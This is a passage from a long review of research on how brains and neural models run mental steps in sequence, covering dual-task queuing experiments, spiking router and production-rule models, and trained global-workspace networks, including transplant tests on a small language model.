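Stages and queues describe the timing without explaining why neurons would behave this way. Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, a team that included Sigman and Dehaene, built a simulation that does. Its model neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes, as real ones do. Between the sensory neurons and the response neurons is a network that they call the router. A single task runs through five steps:

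1. A stimulus excites the lowest sensory layer for 100 milliseconds, and the activity spreads up through the layers. Neurons in the top layer excite one another strongly enough to keep the signal going after the stimulus has gone.
2. The stimulus also activates "task-setting" neurons, which store the instructions. They excite the router neurons that connect this stimulus to the correct response.
3. Those router neurons accumulate the sensory evidence. Without the extra excitation from the task-setting neurons, they stay below threshold, so an irrelevant stimulus can produce strong sensory activity and no response.
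4. When the router neurons reach threshold, the response neurons fire a burst, which stands for the key press.
5. The response neurons then inhibit the sensory, router and task-setting neurons that took part. This reset keeps the network from repeating the response.

When two stimuli arrive close together, the task-setting neurons for the first task suppress those for the second. The second stimulus still travels up the sensory layers without delay, but its router neurons receive too little excitation to accumulate evidence fully. The top sensory layer therefore acts as a buffer, holding the second stimulus until the reset frees the router.

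Zylberberg and colleagues ran the network with gaps from 0 to 800 milliseconds. The second response time fell with a slope of −1 and leveled off after about 300 milliseconds, while the first stayed constant. To imitate the switch from digits to words, they added a sensory layer. As in people, the extra processing fit within the wait and did not further delay the second response. To imitate a number close to 45, they made the sensory evidence more ambiguous, which did delay the second response further. The network also reproduced the long tail of slow responses, the greater variability of the second response at short gaps, and the tendency for a slow first response to be followed by a slow second one.

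The network got fewer than 0.1 percent of trials wrong, whereas the people in the 2005 experiment failed at one or both tasks on 17 percent. The modelers expected so few errors because their stimuli activated separate groups of neurons and were easy to tell apart. They also added a circuit that fixed the order of the tasks in advance. Without it, the network sometimes responded to the second stimulus first.

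A more serious limitation is that the modelers built in the competition that causes the queue. They expect such competition in a brain because people can connect almost any stimulus to almost any response, and there are probably too many possible connections for each to have its own neurons. Each connection would then need a pattern of activity spread over many shared neurons, and two patterns at once would interfere. But the simulated router has a separate population of neurons for every connection, and its queue comes from inhibition between the tasks. The simulation therefore shows that competition in a routing circuit is enough to produce the human pattern of delays, but not whether flexible routing makes a queue unavoidable.

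The router also does less than a workspace would need to do for arithmetic, because it connects stimuli only to movements and doesn't connect processors to each other.

### Watching the second task wait

In 2008 Sigman and Dehaene looked for the queue in brain activity, using the number task followed by the tone task. Electrodes on the scalp showed an early response that always came at the same time after the tone, however busy the person was with the number. A later, more widespread response was delayed along with the key press. Brain scans of a second group showed the same split, with activity in auditory cortex timed to the tone and activity in a network of parietal and prefrontal areas delayed.

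The router model also predicts that a person will miss the second stimulus entirely if the first task takes too long, because the signal in the buffer fades until there is nothing left to route. Psychologists already knew of such misses, which they call the attentional blink, but they had mostly studied them in separate experiments from those on the refractory period.

In *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012) produced both effects with the same stimuli. People judged the pitch of a tone and then looked for a Y or a Z in a rapid stream of letters, with a gap of 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds between tone and target. As the gap increased from 100 to 200 milliseconds, the second response time fell by 1.03 milliseconds for each added millisecond. People also missed more targets at short gaps, especially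 on trials where they had been slow to respond to the tone, as expected if the buffer fades.

The researchers also recorded the brain's magnetic fields during the tasks. The timing of responses about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the target letter didn't depend on whether the person was still busy with the tone. Two later responses, which normally peak at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, were delayed until the first task was finished. When people missed the letter, the two early responses were still present, but the late ones shrank sharply. The last response involved a large part of the frontal cortex.

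This is good evidence that waiting and missing happen at the same point, but it comes from only ten people, selected partly because they missed enough targets. Marti and colleagues also counted a target as missed when the person did not respond to it. Some participants may have seen the letter but failed to respond in time, so the result is stronger evidence about access to a response than about what they experienced.

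A related analysis, *Reducing multi-sensor data to a single time course that reveals experimental effects*, found signs of the buffer. The early response to the second target started on time but lasted longer when the first task took longer. Marti and colleagues had not found a significant change in its duration with their method.

In 2015, Marti, King and Dehaene concluded in *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* that the serial model is incomplete. They trained pattern-recognition software on magnetic recordings of brain activity to follow the series of processes that each task evokes. The two series ran side by side for several hundred milliseconds. Beyond about 500 milliseconds they began to "repel each other", with the first task's processes becoming shorter and the second's becoming longer or coming later. A strict queue would have left the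 first task unchanged. Some overlap of this kind would make it less surprising that people start comparing before they have finished adding.

A newer study's results fit the classic queue more closely. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, scanned 26 people about five times a second. Participants moved their eyes to one of eight places in response to a sound and pressed one of eight buttons in response to a color. Having so many options slowed the decisions, which made them easier to follow. Shortening the gap between the sound and the color from 1,500 to 300 milliseconds delayed the second response by 535 milliseconds and the first by only 32.

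Yue and colleagues trained separate software on each task to tell the two apart when they overlapped. In a network of frontal and parietal areas active in many demanding tasks, information about the first task appeared at its usual time. Information about the second peaked 697 milliseconds later than when people did that task alone. People whose second-task information appeared later also tended to have longer delays in their responses, although the correlation was moderate (0.44) and did not hold for the time of the peak. These scans measure blood flow, which changes slowly, so an overlap of a few hundred milliseconds could easily go undetected. The two studies' results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

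*The effect of task order predictability in audio-visual dual task performance* reports that doing two tasks shifts the timing of perception and movement, in addition to causing the central delay. Jung, Martin and Ruthruff (2020), in *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking*, describe two ways the first movement could delay the second task. It might delay the second movement directly, or people might be checking their first response when they should be choosing the second.

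### Sharing, strategy and practice

Some psychologists think that both decisions run at once and share a limited capacity. Two decisions that start together and each need 400 milliseconds at full capacity would finish at 400 and 800 milliseconds in a queue, but both would finish at 800 if they shared capacity equally. If capacity is shared, the first response should therefore be slower at short gaps. Making the first decision harder should also delay that response more at short gaps than at long ones, because the extra work also runs at reduced capacity.

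The 2006 experiment confirmed the first prediction but not the second. When people did the number task first, closeness to 45 slowed their response to the number by a similar amount at every gap. Sharing should also stretch the late brain responses, but Marti and colleagues found that these responses shifted in time without becoming significantly longer. This is limited evidence against sharing, because with ten people they could have missed a modest change, and the latest response did tend to last longer after a slow first task.

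The example also shows why it is hard to rule out that people can share capacity between tasks. Sharing delays the first answer without speeding up the second, so a sensible person asked to respond quickly would give all their capacity to one task and then to the other. Their response times would be the same whether or not they were able to share.

Meyer and Kieras, among others, have argued that the queue is a strategy, and that people postpone the second task on purpose, for instance to keep their responses in the required order. If so, people should stop queuing when they have no reason to. But in the 2006 experiment, they were free to choose the order and still almost never gave the two responses together. Yue and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people kept queuing even though working in parallel was more efficient and paid more. Deliberate postponement might also involve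 extra brain areas for control, but Yue and colleagues found no frontal or parietal area that was specifically active during dual tasks.

People control part of the process. They can follow an instruction to answer in a fixed order, and preparing for an order takes time. Still, the evidence favors a limit on the central stage that people can work around with strategies but can't remove, at least for tasks they have just learned.

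The effects of practice are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed limit, because training shrinks the delay and in a few experiments has almost eliminated it. Practice could open a direct route from stimulus to response that bypasses the central stage, as Dehaene and Naccache proposed for familiar sequences, or it could make the central stage faster. In the timeline above, cutting the number decision from 550 to 200 milliseconds would reduce the wait from 450 to 100 milliseconds at a 100-millisecond gap and eliminate it at a 200-millisecond gap, even though the two decisions still could not overlap.

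To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to present both stimuli at the same time after training, because even a short first decision should then delay the second. The absence of a delay would still be ambiguous if the second stimulus took much longer to perceive, since the first decision might be over by then. Sigman and Dehaene suggested also looking at how much response times vary. In their model, the central decision causes most of this variation, so a task that no longer passes through it should take nearly the same time on every trial, as well as being immune to interference.

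## How a circuit could run a sequence of steps

A router that connects one stimulus at a time to one response can explain why tasks queue, but to run a chain of steps, the circuit must also keep the result of each operation and use it to choose the next one. In 2011 Zylberberg, Dehaene, Pieter Roelfsema and Sigman proposed how neurons might do this, which gave Dehaene's "human Turing machine" a mechanism. They combined the production system, a type of computer program, with neuroscientists' findings about simple decisions in monkeys.

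### Rules that compete

A production system is a set of if-then rules, called production rules, that read and change a memory. One rule might be "if memory contains 10 × 12, replace it with 120". A conventional program checks which rules match and applies one. In the human Turing machine, each rule has its own group of "production" neurons, which become more active as memory and the senses supply evidence that the rule applies. The first group to reach a threshold suppresses the others and carries out its rule.

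According to Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (2019), a rule in this proposal can trigger a movement, change the contents of memory, bring back latent information, or activate a specialized processor. The production neurons then receive different evidence, and a new competition begins. All the groups weigh their evidence continuously and in parallel, but only one group wins at a time, so the steps happen one after another.

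In a simple form, the evidence x for each rule grows like this:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + e × Δt + noise

The rule fires when x reaches a threshold. The rate e is a weighted sum of the active memory and sensory signals, so the weights set the rule's "if" condition. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 100, rule A gains 1 point per millisecond and rule B gains 0.8. Without noise, A fires after 100 milliseconds, and B loses most of the 80 points it has by then. With noise, B sometimes reaches the threshold first. A higher threshold makes such mistakes rarer but slows every step.

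The idea goes back to recordings from monkeys that watched moving dots and reported their direction with an eye movement. As Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013) explain in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, neurons in a parietal area grew steadily more active before the eyes moved. Their activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, but it always reached the same level just before the eye movement.

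Human decisions about numbers fit the same description. In Edge's *The Universal Algorithm For Human Decisions*, Dehaene notes that people take nearly half a second to decide that 4 is smaller than 5, and that the time for the same digit varies from about 300 to 800 milliseconds. Noisy evidence would produce that variation. He describes a calculation with several digits as a series of such decisions. The human Turing machine is based on the assumption that choosing what to think next works like choosing where to look, which may not be true.

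Thresholds would also solve a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann raised about long calculations in analog systems, where early errors grow as later steps build on them. Dehaene and Sigman (2012), in *From a single decision to a multi-step algorithm*, propose that each decision in a chain accumulates evidence up to a threshold and forwards only its result. If the evidence slightly favors 6 over 5 and 7, the next step receives only the 6. The drawback is that when noise tips the decision toward 7, the next step receives the 7 without any information about how close the decision was.

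### A multiplication, one rule at a time

Sotala illustrates the proposal with 12 × 13, which someone might work out as 12 × 10 plus 12 × 3. The rules in this table are one possible set:

| Held in memory | Rules that compete | Rule that fires | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 13 | multiply 12 by 10; multiply 12 by 3 | multiply 12 by 10 | 120 enters memory |
| 12 × 13, 120 | multiply 12 by 3; say the result | multiply 12 by 3 | 36 enters memory |
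| 12 × 13, 120, 36 | add the partial results; say the result | add the partial results | 156 replaces 120 and 36 |
| 12 × 13, 156 | say the result; start again | say the result | the person says "156" |

No single rule contains the whole procedure. The rule for adding has little support until both partial results are in memory, and a person who forgot the 120 might multiply by ten again. If an experimenter could replace the 120 with 130 before the third step, the answer would be 166. Swap experiments are designed to detect this kind of dependence on intermediate results.

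The evidence for each rule starts afresh whenever the contents of memory change. Sotala points out that this doesn't explain how people make some decisions by recalling several considerations in turn and adding up their weight, for example when they choose between an apple and a chocolate bar. Sotala suggests that a second set of accumulators keeps its totals across these changes.

### Variables made of connections

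The table works only if neurons can keep track of which number is which. To count from 2 to 6, a circuit needs something that stands for the current count, whatever that count is, as a variable would in a computer program. The 2013 neuronal device represents each variable with a pointer, a group of neurons that attaches temporarily to a value. Each value of a number variable is a separate group of neurons in a map of numbers.

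To assign a value, the circuit activates the pointer and the number together, which strengthens the connection between them. Both can then become inactive, because the connection stores the value. The added strength decays exponentially over a few hundred milliseconds. With a time constant of 200 milliseconds, 37 percent of it would remain after 200 milliseconds and 5 percent after 600. The circuit therefore has to refresh any variable it will use again.

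To retrieve the value, the circuit activates the pointer and makes all the numbers compete. The strengthened connection favors the stored number. The circuit can then copy the value to a second variable by activating that variable's pointer while the number is still active. To compare two variables, it activates both pointers and sets the threshold so high that a number fires only if it receives input from both, which means the variables hold the same value.

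A stored value in this memory stays inactive until a rule triggers its retrieval, unlike the content of a workspace that broadcasts constantly. The circuit can hold many connections at once, but each map can retrieve only one value at a time, so access limits the circuit more than storage does.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested the design on counting. The variable Count starts at 2 and the variable End stays at 6. Five rules form a loop:

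1. PrepareNext retrieves 2, the value of Count, and activates a "2 → 3" unit, which stores the knowledge that 3 follows 2.
2. IncrementCount silences the number map. This allows the "2 → 3" unit to activate 3, and Count attaches itself to 3.
3. ClearNext switches off the "2 → 3" unit so that it can't change the count again.
4. RetrieveEnd retrieves 6, which refreshes its fading connection to End.
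5. CheckEqual compares Count with End. They differ, so PrepareNext wins the next competition.

Each rule leaves memory in a state that favors the next rule until Count reaches 6, when the comparison instead activates a memory unit that supports a sixth rule, Halt. The first two rules together add one to the count. In earlier versions a single rule did this, but the number and the transition were active at the same time and the count ran out of control.

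The loop repeats as often as the task requires, and the result of each comparison determines what happens next. Counting from 2 to 6 takes 21 rule firings. The modelers expect a brain to fire one rule every 100 to 250 milliseconds, so the count would take about two to five seconds, which is slower than most adults count. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that long practice stores whole routines in the connections of a map, so that a child who has learned to count in threes can go from 4 to 7 in one operation.

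Counting mostly involves a single map, but the second test, a puzzle with colored blocks, requires vision, memory and movement to work together. The blocks stand in three columns, and the network may move one top block at a time until they form a single column in a given order. It compares the target column with the goal from the bottom up. At the first mismatch, it removes the wrong block and any above it, searches the other columns for the right color, uncovers that block and moves it into place, then checks again. The network can solve any puzzle of this restricted kind. Some of its intermediate results are stored outside the network, in the arrangement of the blocks, much as a person keeps intermediate results on paper.

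The design worked in both tests, but under easy conditions. The modelers gave every unit a meaning and set every parameter by hand. They also ran the simulations without external noise, so only the rule with the most support rose above its resting activity. No other rule came close to winning, so the simulations did not test whether thresholds keep noise from building up over a long chain.

### A spiking model of "add two, then compare"

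*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) presents a model for Sackur and Dehaene's task. Its processors (Visual, Add, Subtract, Compare and Motor) exchange numbers through a global workspace. Groups of spiking neurons represent each number as a long vector. Candidates for the workspace compete, and the winner sustains its own activity after its input ends. A new candidate must exceed the winner by a set margin to replace it.

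Gates control what each processor sends to the workspace and receives from it, and the production rules open these gates. "Get" rules bring a processor's output into the workspace, and "Set" rules deliver the workspace's content to a processor. For example, when the digit is 4 and the task is to add two, Get Visual puts 4 in the workspace and Set Add sends it to the Add processor. Get Add then puts 6 in the workspace, and Set Compare sends it to the Compare processor. Get Compare puts the answer "more" in the workspace, and Set Motor sends it to the motor processor.

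The router, modeled on loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, selects a rule according to the task, the previous rule and whether the active processor has produced a result. Its choice doesn't depend on the result's value, so although each operation uses the previous result, the order of operations would be the same for every digit. An instruction such as "if the sum is above five, halve it" would require further rules.

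Compare accumulates evidence at a rate of c/τ, where c is 1 if its input is larger than five and −1 if it is smaller, and τ sets the speed. Because Visual connects directly to Compare, this accumulation can begin with the 4, before the 6 arrives, as it seems to in people.

Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the digits in Sackur and Dehaene's task wrap around, as Chateau-Laurent describes it, so 8 plus two gives 2, and 2 minus two gives 8. Each instruction therefore has two conflict digits instead of one. Someone who compared the original digit with five would be right only half the time, no better than chance.

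Chateau-Laurent fitted the model to people's response times and then compared the two in more detail. Chaining added 94 milliseconds to the model's median response time and 85 to people's. Conflict added 14 milliseconds in the model and 20 in people, while a digit close to five in the plain comparison task added 15 in the model and 36 in people. People made more errors on conflict trials, whereas the model made fewer, and refitting it to both errors and response times did not help. The human figures are also somewhat uncertain, because Chateau-Laurent's analysis of the data gave different results from the published ones, and consulting Sackur did not clear up why.

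The largest version of the model ran a longer chain, adding one 50 times in a row and reporting the right total on 82 percent of trials. If errors at each step are independent, about 99.6 percent of single steps succeeded. But each addition had its own processor, which recognized only one number, whereas a person would presumably use the same knowledge of addition each time.

According to Chateau-Laurent and colleagues, chaining fails with unseen digits because those digits stay outside the workspace. A number outside the workspace fades quickly and affects only processors directly connected to its source. A masked digit could therefore influence one operation, but the result would not last long enough, or travel far enough, to start a second operation that has no such connection. A number inside the workspace lasts, and the router can send it to any processor.

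Chateau-Laurent left the masking experiment for later work and considers the model compatible with the results by construction. But the current circuit could not reproduce them. Its only direct connection runs from Visual to Compare, so an unseen digit could not reach Add, even though people can add two to a digit they do not see. Compare also could not reach Motor without the workspace. A modeler could add the missing connections and leave out the one from Add to Compare. The chain would then fail for unseen digits, but only because the modeler chose which processors could communicate directly.

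Brain recordings could help decide between this spiking model and the 2011 proposal by measuring the P3, a large electrical wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person consciously sees something. In the 2011 proposal, a P3 accompanies every rule that fires, while in the spiking model it appears when new content enters the workspace. Each step of a chain uses one Set rule and one Get rule, so with these rules the 2011 proposal predicts two P3s per step and the spiking model predicts one.

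### One slot for the current problem

These models owe much of their design to ACT-R and Soar, two cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of how a mind is organized. John Anderson and his colleagues built ACT-R to model human behavior, while Soar's developers mainly wanted to build capable artificial agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a cycle that the two share. Working memory determines which internal action the system selects, and that action changes working memory. Actions run one at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. The neural models keep this cycle but select each action through a race between groups of neurons.

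Soar's working memory has no size limit, while ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers that each hold one "chunk", a small bundle of linked facts. An ACT-R model therefore often has to put intermediate results into long-term memory and fetch them back. If no action applies in Soar, or several apply and it can't choose between them, it sets up a subgoal to work out what to do. A race between noisy accumulators would usually select a rule even if none had much support.

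One of ACT-R's buffers holds the "problem state", which corresponds closely to an intermediate result. Someone solving 3x − 10 = 2 in their head would use it to hold 3x = 12. According to *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (Borst, Taatgen and colleagues, 2010), this buffer holds only one chunk, and changing its content takes about 200 milliseconds. The previous content remains in long-term memory, but retrieving it takes time and sometimes brings back the wrong item. People don't need the buffer for a result they have written on paper.

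The problem-state buffer is not a global workspace, because its content reaches the other modules only when a production rule passes it on, and the rules also read several other buffers. ACT-R therefore has at least two bottlenecks, one for selecting a rule and one for holding a problem state. *Multitasking While Driving* compares the two as explanations of why a memory task interferes with steering.

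Borst and colleagues tested the second bottleneck by having people alternate between entering one digit of a long subtraction and typing one letter of a word. In the hard version of the subtraction, people had to remember whether they were borrowing from the next column, and in the hard version of the typing, they had to remember the word and their place in it. When both tasks were hard, people made more errors in both and typed more slowly than the difficulty of each task alone would predict.

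ACT-R also predicted an extra rise in activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, when both tasks were hard. Brain scans of ten people gave this only weak support. The effect was barely significant when people also had to listen to a story (p = 0.049) and absent when they did not.

It is also uncertain whether people use this buffer for a sum they need only briefly. In Sackur and Dehaene's task, chaining added 85 milliseconds to the comparison. In ACT-R, changing the problem state takes more than twice that long, not counting the addition. Either much of the addition and the change of problem state overlaps with the comparison, or the sum reaches the comparison in some faster way.

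### Signs of a program in the brain

Dehaene and Sigman cite several recordings from monkeys as evidence that brains divide a task into steps. In a study by Moro and colleagues, monkeys performed two visual operations in different orders, and activity in the primary visual cortex followed that order. Sigala and colleagues found distinct patterns of prefrontal activity during successive events in a complex task. Fujii and Graybiel found prefrontal neurons that fired at the start and end of a sequence.

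These findings fit a series of discrete states, but a network that replayed a memorized sequence could produce them too. Better evidence for competing rules would be neurons that accumulate evidence for an internal action, such as a shift of attention, when the animal doesn't move. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted such neurons, for instance in the frontal eye fields, which help direct the eyes. They also noted that it is hard to train monkeys on tasks with many steps.

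### Where the rules come from

The neural models start with their rules built in. Zylberberg and colleagues wrote the counting program themselves and left learning for later work, and Chateau-Laurent specified by hand what supports each Get and Set rule. An earlier network by Dehaene and Changeux relied less on a fixed program, solving a similar puzzle by choosing moves based on how far the current arrangement was from the goal.

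Laird describes two ways ACT-R and Soar learn. The first uses rewards to adjust each rule's utility, an estimate of how worthwhile the rule is to use. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that this separates whether a rule can apply from whether it is likely to help. The second combines existing rules. If one ACT-R rule retrieves 4 + 2 = 6 and the next uses the 6, the system can merge them into a rule that skips the retrieval. The new rule starts with a low utility and replaces the old pair only after many repetitions.

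In the add-and-compare task, merging could eventually produce the rule "if the digit is 4, answer larger". The circuit would then no longer produce the intermediate 6, so there would be no 6 to alter in order to change the answer. This is one way practice could create the predicted direct connection between two operations. The merged rule would still have to win its own competition, so practice would not necessarily remove the queue between separate tasks. Dehaene and Sigman cite an experiment by Kamienkowski and colleagues in which thousands of practice trials shortened the central decisions but left them serial.

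Neither kind of learning explains how a person carries out a new instruction soon after hearing it. Learning from rewards takes repeated attempts, and merging rules requires rules that already work. In the spiking model, the instruction is just a label for a task whose rules the modeler has already written. The model can switch between known programs, but it can't assemble a new one from a sentence, and the workspace is supposed to explain that kind of flexibility. Training can replace some of the handwritten rules. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), a network learns its own routing, but it does so from many examples, not by following an instruction the first time.

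## Networks trained with a built-in workspace

A hand-built circuit does only what its designers built into it, so researchers have also made networks that contain modules and a workspace but must learn how to use them. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen explains in *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l'Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne* why such networks are useful for testing workspace theory. If a brain experiment contradicts the theory, the theory may be wrong, or the researchers may have misidentified the neurons that form the workspace. In an artificial network, researchers know which part is the workspace because they put it there, but they don't know in advance whether training will make the network chain its steps through it.

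### Adding by counting up

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* describes a network by Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen that adds by counting up, as young children often do. It has three modules. The input module reads a digit, the increment module adds one to a number, and the output module gives the answer. The modules exchange numbers only through the workspace.

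A router controls a gate for each module. The three gates take values between 0 and 1 that always sum to 1. Leaving aside some detail about how the gates also scale what each module reads, the workspace changes like this at every step:

new content = g₁ × (digit from the input module) + g₂ × (old content plus one) + g₃ × (old content, as read by the output module)

When g₂ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the number in the workspace goes up by one. To add three to 2, the router should open the gates in this order:

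| Step | Open gate | Number in the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | input | 2 |
| 2 | increment | 3 |
| 3 | increment | 4 |
| 4 | increment | 5 |
| 5 | output | 5, which becomes the answer |

In the simpler of two versions, the researchers set everything by hand except the router. The router is an LSTM, a kind of network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Nobody showed it the correct order of gates. It learned from errors in the network's answers over 20 time steps, which rewarded it for reaching the right answer early. After training, it opened the gates in the expected order and the network answered every combination correctly, from 1 + 0 to 9 + 9. (The network gives only the last digit of a sum, so 9 + 9 is 8.)

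The second version takes images of handwritten digits as input and learns more of its parts, though in stages. The researchers first trained the module that encodes images, and then the connections that translate between images, digits and the workspace. Next they trained the increment module while supplying the correct order of gates. They trained the router last. This version got 90.0 percent of test sums right, and it often kept incrementing after giving its answer. So a network can learn the operation and when to call it, but this one learned the two separately. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen had also decided beforehand that an addition would consist of repeated increments.

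The intermediate results in this network pass through the workspace. The router receives the number to be added but not the digit it is added to, so it can't work out the sum by itself. The running count exists only in the workspace. If someone replaced the 4 in the table with a 7, the next increment would produce an 8.

However, the router doesn't use that count to choose the next step. When told to add three, it opens the increment gate three times, whatever number is in the workspace. It could not follow a branching instruction, because it has no access to the result that should decide the next step. Chateau-Laurent's earlier spiking model had the same limitation. The router also decides which module reads the workspace at each step, so the system is closer to a switchboard than to a broadcast. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest that a later router could open its gates based on what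 the workspace and modules contain.

### Longer chains than the network has practiced

If the network has learned a procedure, it should be able to add numbers it has never practiced adding. To test this, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen retrained the hand-set version with some numbers missing. For example, they trained it to add the numbers from 1 to 7 and then tested it on adding 9, which takes two more increments than any chain it had learned. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM and a small transformer, which had the same 20 time steps but no modules or workspace.

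The workspace network did significantly better than both other networks in every comparison except one, in which the networks had practiced adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 8. The other two handled some numbers they hadn't practiced, but they did worse the further a number was outside the practiced range.

The networks' internal activity suggests why. The LSTM and the transformer settled almost immediately into a state that depended on the number to add, as if they had memorized an answer for each problem. In the workspace network, the time needed to reach a confident answer grew in proportion to the number to add. People in the pointing experiment also took longer to add larger numbers.

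The comparison doesn't show that the workspace caused the advantage, because the workspace network started with a module that adds one perfectly, while the other two had to learn arithmetic from examples. A network with the same module and some other way of calling it might have generalized just as well. A fair test would give all three networks the module and check whether the workspace still helps.

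Other work from VanRullen's group separates the selection of inputs from the workspace more carefully. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) froze a trained workspace and trained only a small selector that decides which inputs to rely on. The selector made the network more robust when some inputs were noisy, and it generalized to a type of input it had not been trained on. Because the workspace did not change, the improvement must have come from the selection. But these tasks involve combining several inputs at once and don't require passing a result from one step to the next.

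### Who does the computing?

A common way to test whether a network needs its built-in workspace is to remove it. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) did this with small artificial agents whose workspace had four memory slots. Disabling all four made the agents' scores on measures of access to information collapse. In the same study, broadcasting amplified noise inside the workspace, which would be a problem for a long chain of mental steps unless something removed the noise at each step.

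An ablation of this kind shows that information flows through a channel, but not what the modules at either end do. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates the problem with two modules, one with records of who is holding what and the other with records of where people are. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?" but fails once the researchers cut the channel. The first module may have sent the name of the person holding the football, and the second may have looked up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination. Or the first module may somehow have worked out the location by itself and the second only passed it on, which is relay. Only recombination counts as chaining through the workspace.

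An ordinary swap experiment may not show whether a message contains the intermediate result or the final answer. Suppose the network is asked where the football is. In the first input, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and everyone is in the same place as before. The experimenter takes a message from the network's run on the second input and inserts it into the run on the first. If the answer changes from "room" to "hospital", the message affected the answer, but it could have contained either "Bill" or "hospital".

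He and Wu solve this by changing the second input so that Bill is in the kitchen. They then transplant the message from the second input into the first, where the receiving module's memory still places Bill in the hospital. There are now three possible results:

| What the receiving module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| ignores it | room |
| relays the answer it contains | kitchen |
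| recombines it with its own memory | hospital |

"Hospital" is the wrong answer for both inputs. The network can produce it only by combining who holds the football in one input with where that person is in the other.

To check that the test works, the researchers built small networks whose layout allowed only relay or only recombination. They trained two of each kind and ran 1,024 transplants on each network. The test identified the computation correctly in all 4,096 cases, even though all four networks depended on their channels and answered every question correctly without a transplant.

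### A language model with split memories

He and Wu then applied the test to AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a small language model whose modules can exchange information only through the broadcast. The model reads short descriptions of a world with four people, four objects and four places. One module can read only the sentences about who holds what, and another only those about where people are. Two more modules have no memory to read but still compete for the workspace.

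To produce each token, the model runs through four rounds. In each round, every module writes a message, and a learned competition assigns weights to the messages. The weighted mixture goes to all four modules and helps determine what each one looks up next. If the model works as intended, the object module finds Jeff in one round, and the place module looks up Jeff in a later one. The part of the model that chooses the output token receives the question, the answer so far, and the state and last lookup of the module responsible for answering, but it doesn't have access to the workspace.

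He and Wu fixed which memory each module reads and which module answers each type of question. Training, which used only the correct answers, determined the rest, including what the messages contain. The researchers never told the model that it needed to find a person first. They trained four main models, using two sets of invented worlds and two random starting points for each set.

The first of the four tests is whether the model depends on the broadcast. The models answered 2,006 of 2,048 new two-step questions correctly, or 98 percent. With the broadcast set to zero, their accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on two-step questions and by at most 2.3 points on one-step questions. They still answered 21 to 27 percent of the two-step questions correctly, but an ideal guesser using only the answering module's memory would have got 46 to 53 percent, so training had made the models more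 dependent on the workspace than the design required.

The second test, the transplant, produced the recombined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when the researchers left the messages alone. The models relayed the other input's answer in 1.0 percent of cases and kept their original answer in 0.7 percent. Memorized combinations can't explain this success, because the models did about as well when the particular link between object, person and place had never occurred in training, answering 517 of 534 such questions correctly.

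The third test asks how the message has its effect. A module searches its memory with a query, much as attention does in a transformer. If the message works by telling the module whom to look up, changing the query should be enough to change the answer. He and Wu therefore varied the message and the query separately during the last lookup:

| Message | Query | Recombined answers |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.4% |
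| transplanted | changed by the transplant | 97.2% |
| transplanted | put back to the original | 0.4% |
| original | copied from the transplant run | 97.2% |

When the original query was put back with the transplanted message still in place, the model returned to its original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Copying only the new query into an otherwise unchanged run had the same effect as the transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The weight of the lookup also moved from Jeff's record to Bill's.

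Random changes of the same size to the query left 93 to 97 percent of the transplant's effect in place, so not just any disturbance of the query undoes it. The researchers also took a message from an input in which a third person, Cara, held the football, and installed only the query that this message had produced. The model then gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, so the query specifies a particular person.

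AFGW's design may make this result more likely, because the part that chooses the output reads the last lookup directly. In four models without that connection, the message still worked by changing what the module looked up, but the effect was spread over several rounds instead of concentrated in the last one.

The fourth test concerns broadcast. He and Wu trained a version in which three modules receive the same message. One module stores where people are, another stores a color for each person, and the third stores what each person may access. Transplanting a single message made all three modules give their own recombined answers in 84 percent of cases, up from 3 percent without the transplant. The three modules never all copied the answers that belonged to the other input.

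### Same design, different computation

The split of facts between AFGW's modules does not seem to fully explain these results. In another set of models, He and Wu let one module read both memories, so it could have worked out the whole answer alone. Eight such models still recombined in about 97 percent of cases.

Changing only the training data was enough to produce relay. The researchers trained two models with the same starting point and the same design. In both, the sending module could read both memories. For one model, they scrambled the places in the receiving module's memory during training but kept the correct answers, so that only the sending module could work them out. The other model learned from intact memories. At test time, both had intact memories, and each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly. Both failed without the workspace, answering 45 and 121 questions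 correctly.

An ordinary swap also had the same effect on both models, changing every answer to the one that belonged to the other input. In the three-answer test, however, the model trained on scrambled memories relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. When the researchers scrambled the receiving module's records in only a quarter of the two-step training examples, four further models still relayed in 428 to 512 of the 512 cases.

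A network can also chain its steps without using the broadcast. He and Wu built another model with four modules, a competition for the workspace and a broadcast to all modules, but they let one module read every record and the output stage read the workspace directly. The model learned to answer questions about short stories in which people pick things up and move around. Two copies answered every test question correctly, including the half that needed two steps.

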